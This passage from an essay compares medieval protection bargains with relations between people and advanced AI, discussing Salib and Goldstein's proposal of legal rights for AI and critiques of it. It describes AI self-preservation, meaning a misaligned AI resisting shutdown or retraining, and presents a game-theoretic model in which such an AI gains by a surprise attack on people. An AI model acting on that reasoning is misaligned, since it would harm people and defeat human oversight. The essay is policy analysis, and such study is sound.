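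Some church dependants in the Rhineland were fairly comfortable, which mildly supports this view. But Thompson's argument depends on people producing something the AI wants. An AI that did not need their goods would gain nothing by treating them well, however long it could wait. A bad protector that can wait for ever is also worse than a mortal one, because its subjects cannot hope to outlive it.

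An AI protector might change more often than an abbey did. Salib and Goldstein cite OpenAI's notice of January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. A company can replace a model, or change its behaviour with an update, while keeping the same customers and records. Those customers might be in the position of the English farmers who chose one lord before 1066 and had another soon afterwards.

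### Bargains that might hold

Some people, such as the miller at Farfa and many English farmers before 1066, benefited from medieval protection. They usually had a skill or property that the lord wanted, another lord to go to, or a court that would hear them.

Salib and Goldstein think law could create a similar balance between people and AI. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. They would protect the stronger party because, they argue, AI systems whose aims differ from their owners' can expect under current law that their owners will shut them down or retrain them. Such a system has little to lose by attacking first, and people who know this have a reason to attack first too.

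In their illustration, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000, and if both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A single trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each has gained more than a successful surprise attack would have brought. An AI that owned property would also have something a court could take away, so the threat of punishment could begin to deter it.

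The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If each side instead values the next trade at *d* times the present one, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that relaxing the assumption would in general only mean that more trades were needed. Trades made seconds apart could easily keep *d* high enough, but large yearly bargains might not be enough unless each was worth far more than 3.

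Evidence from human conflicts supports the general idea that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In one experiment, researchers gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. However, the groups in these studies were far more equal in ability than people and an advanced AI might be.

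Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights they propose will not make people safer if human labour and resources lose their value to AI. They also set aside AI systems powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk to themselves. Their case is strongest while AI is very roughly as capable as people and both sides still have something to trade.

*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a reason AI systems might respect such an arrangement for longer. It proposes that they should own the computing power they need to exist and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They would then benefit from the law's protection against each other as well as against people. The proposal doesn't settle how to count individuals that can copy themselves or who decides which systems qualify.

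Mohseni doubts that law alone can solve the problem. Once people had lost all power over AI systems, the law would bind those systems only if another AI enforced it or the systems had been built to obey it. People would then depend on the enforcer's aims or on the builders' success. AI systems might also have good reasons to uphold property law among themselves without extending it to people, much as Henry II's courts protected free tenants but not villeins.
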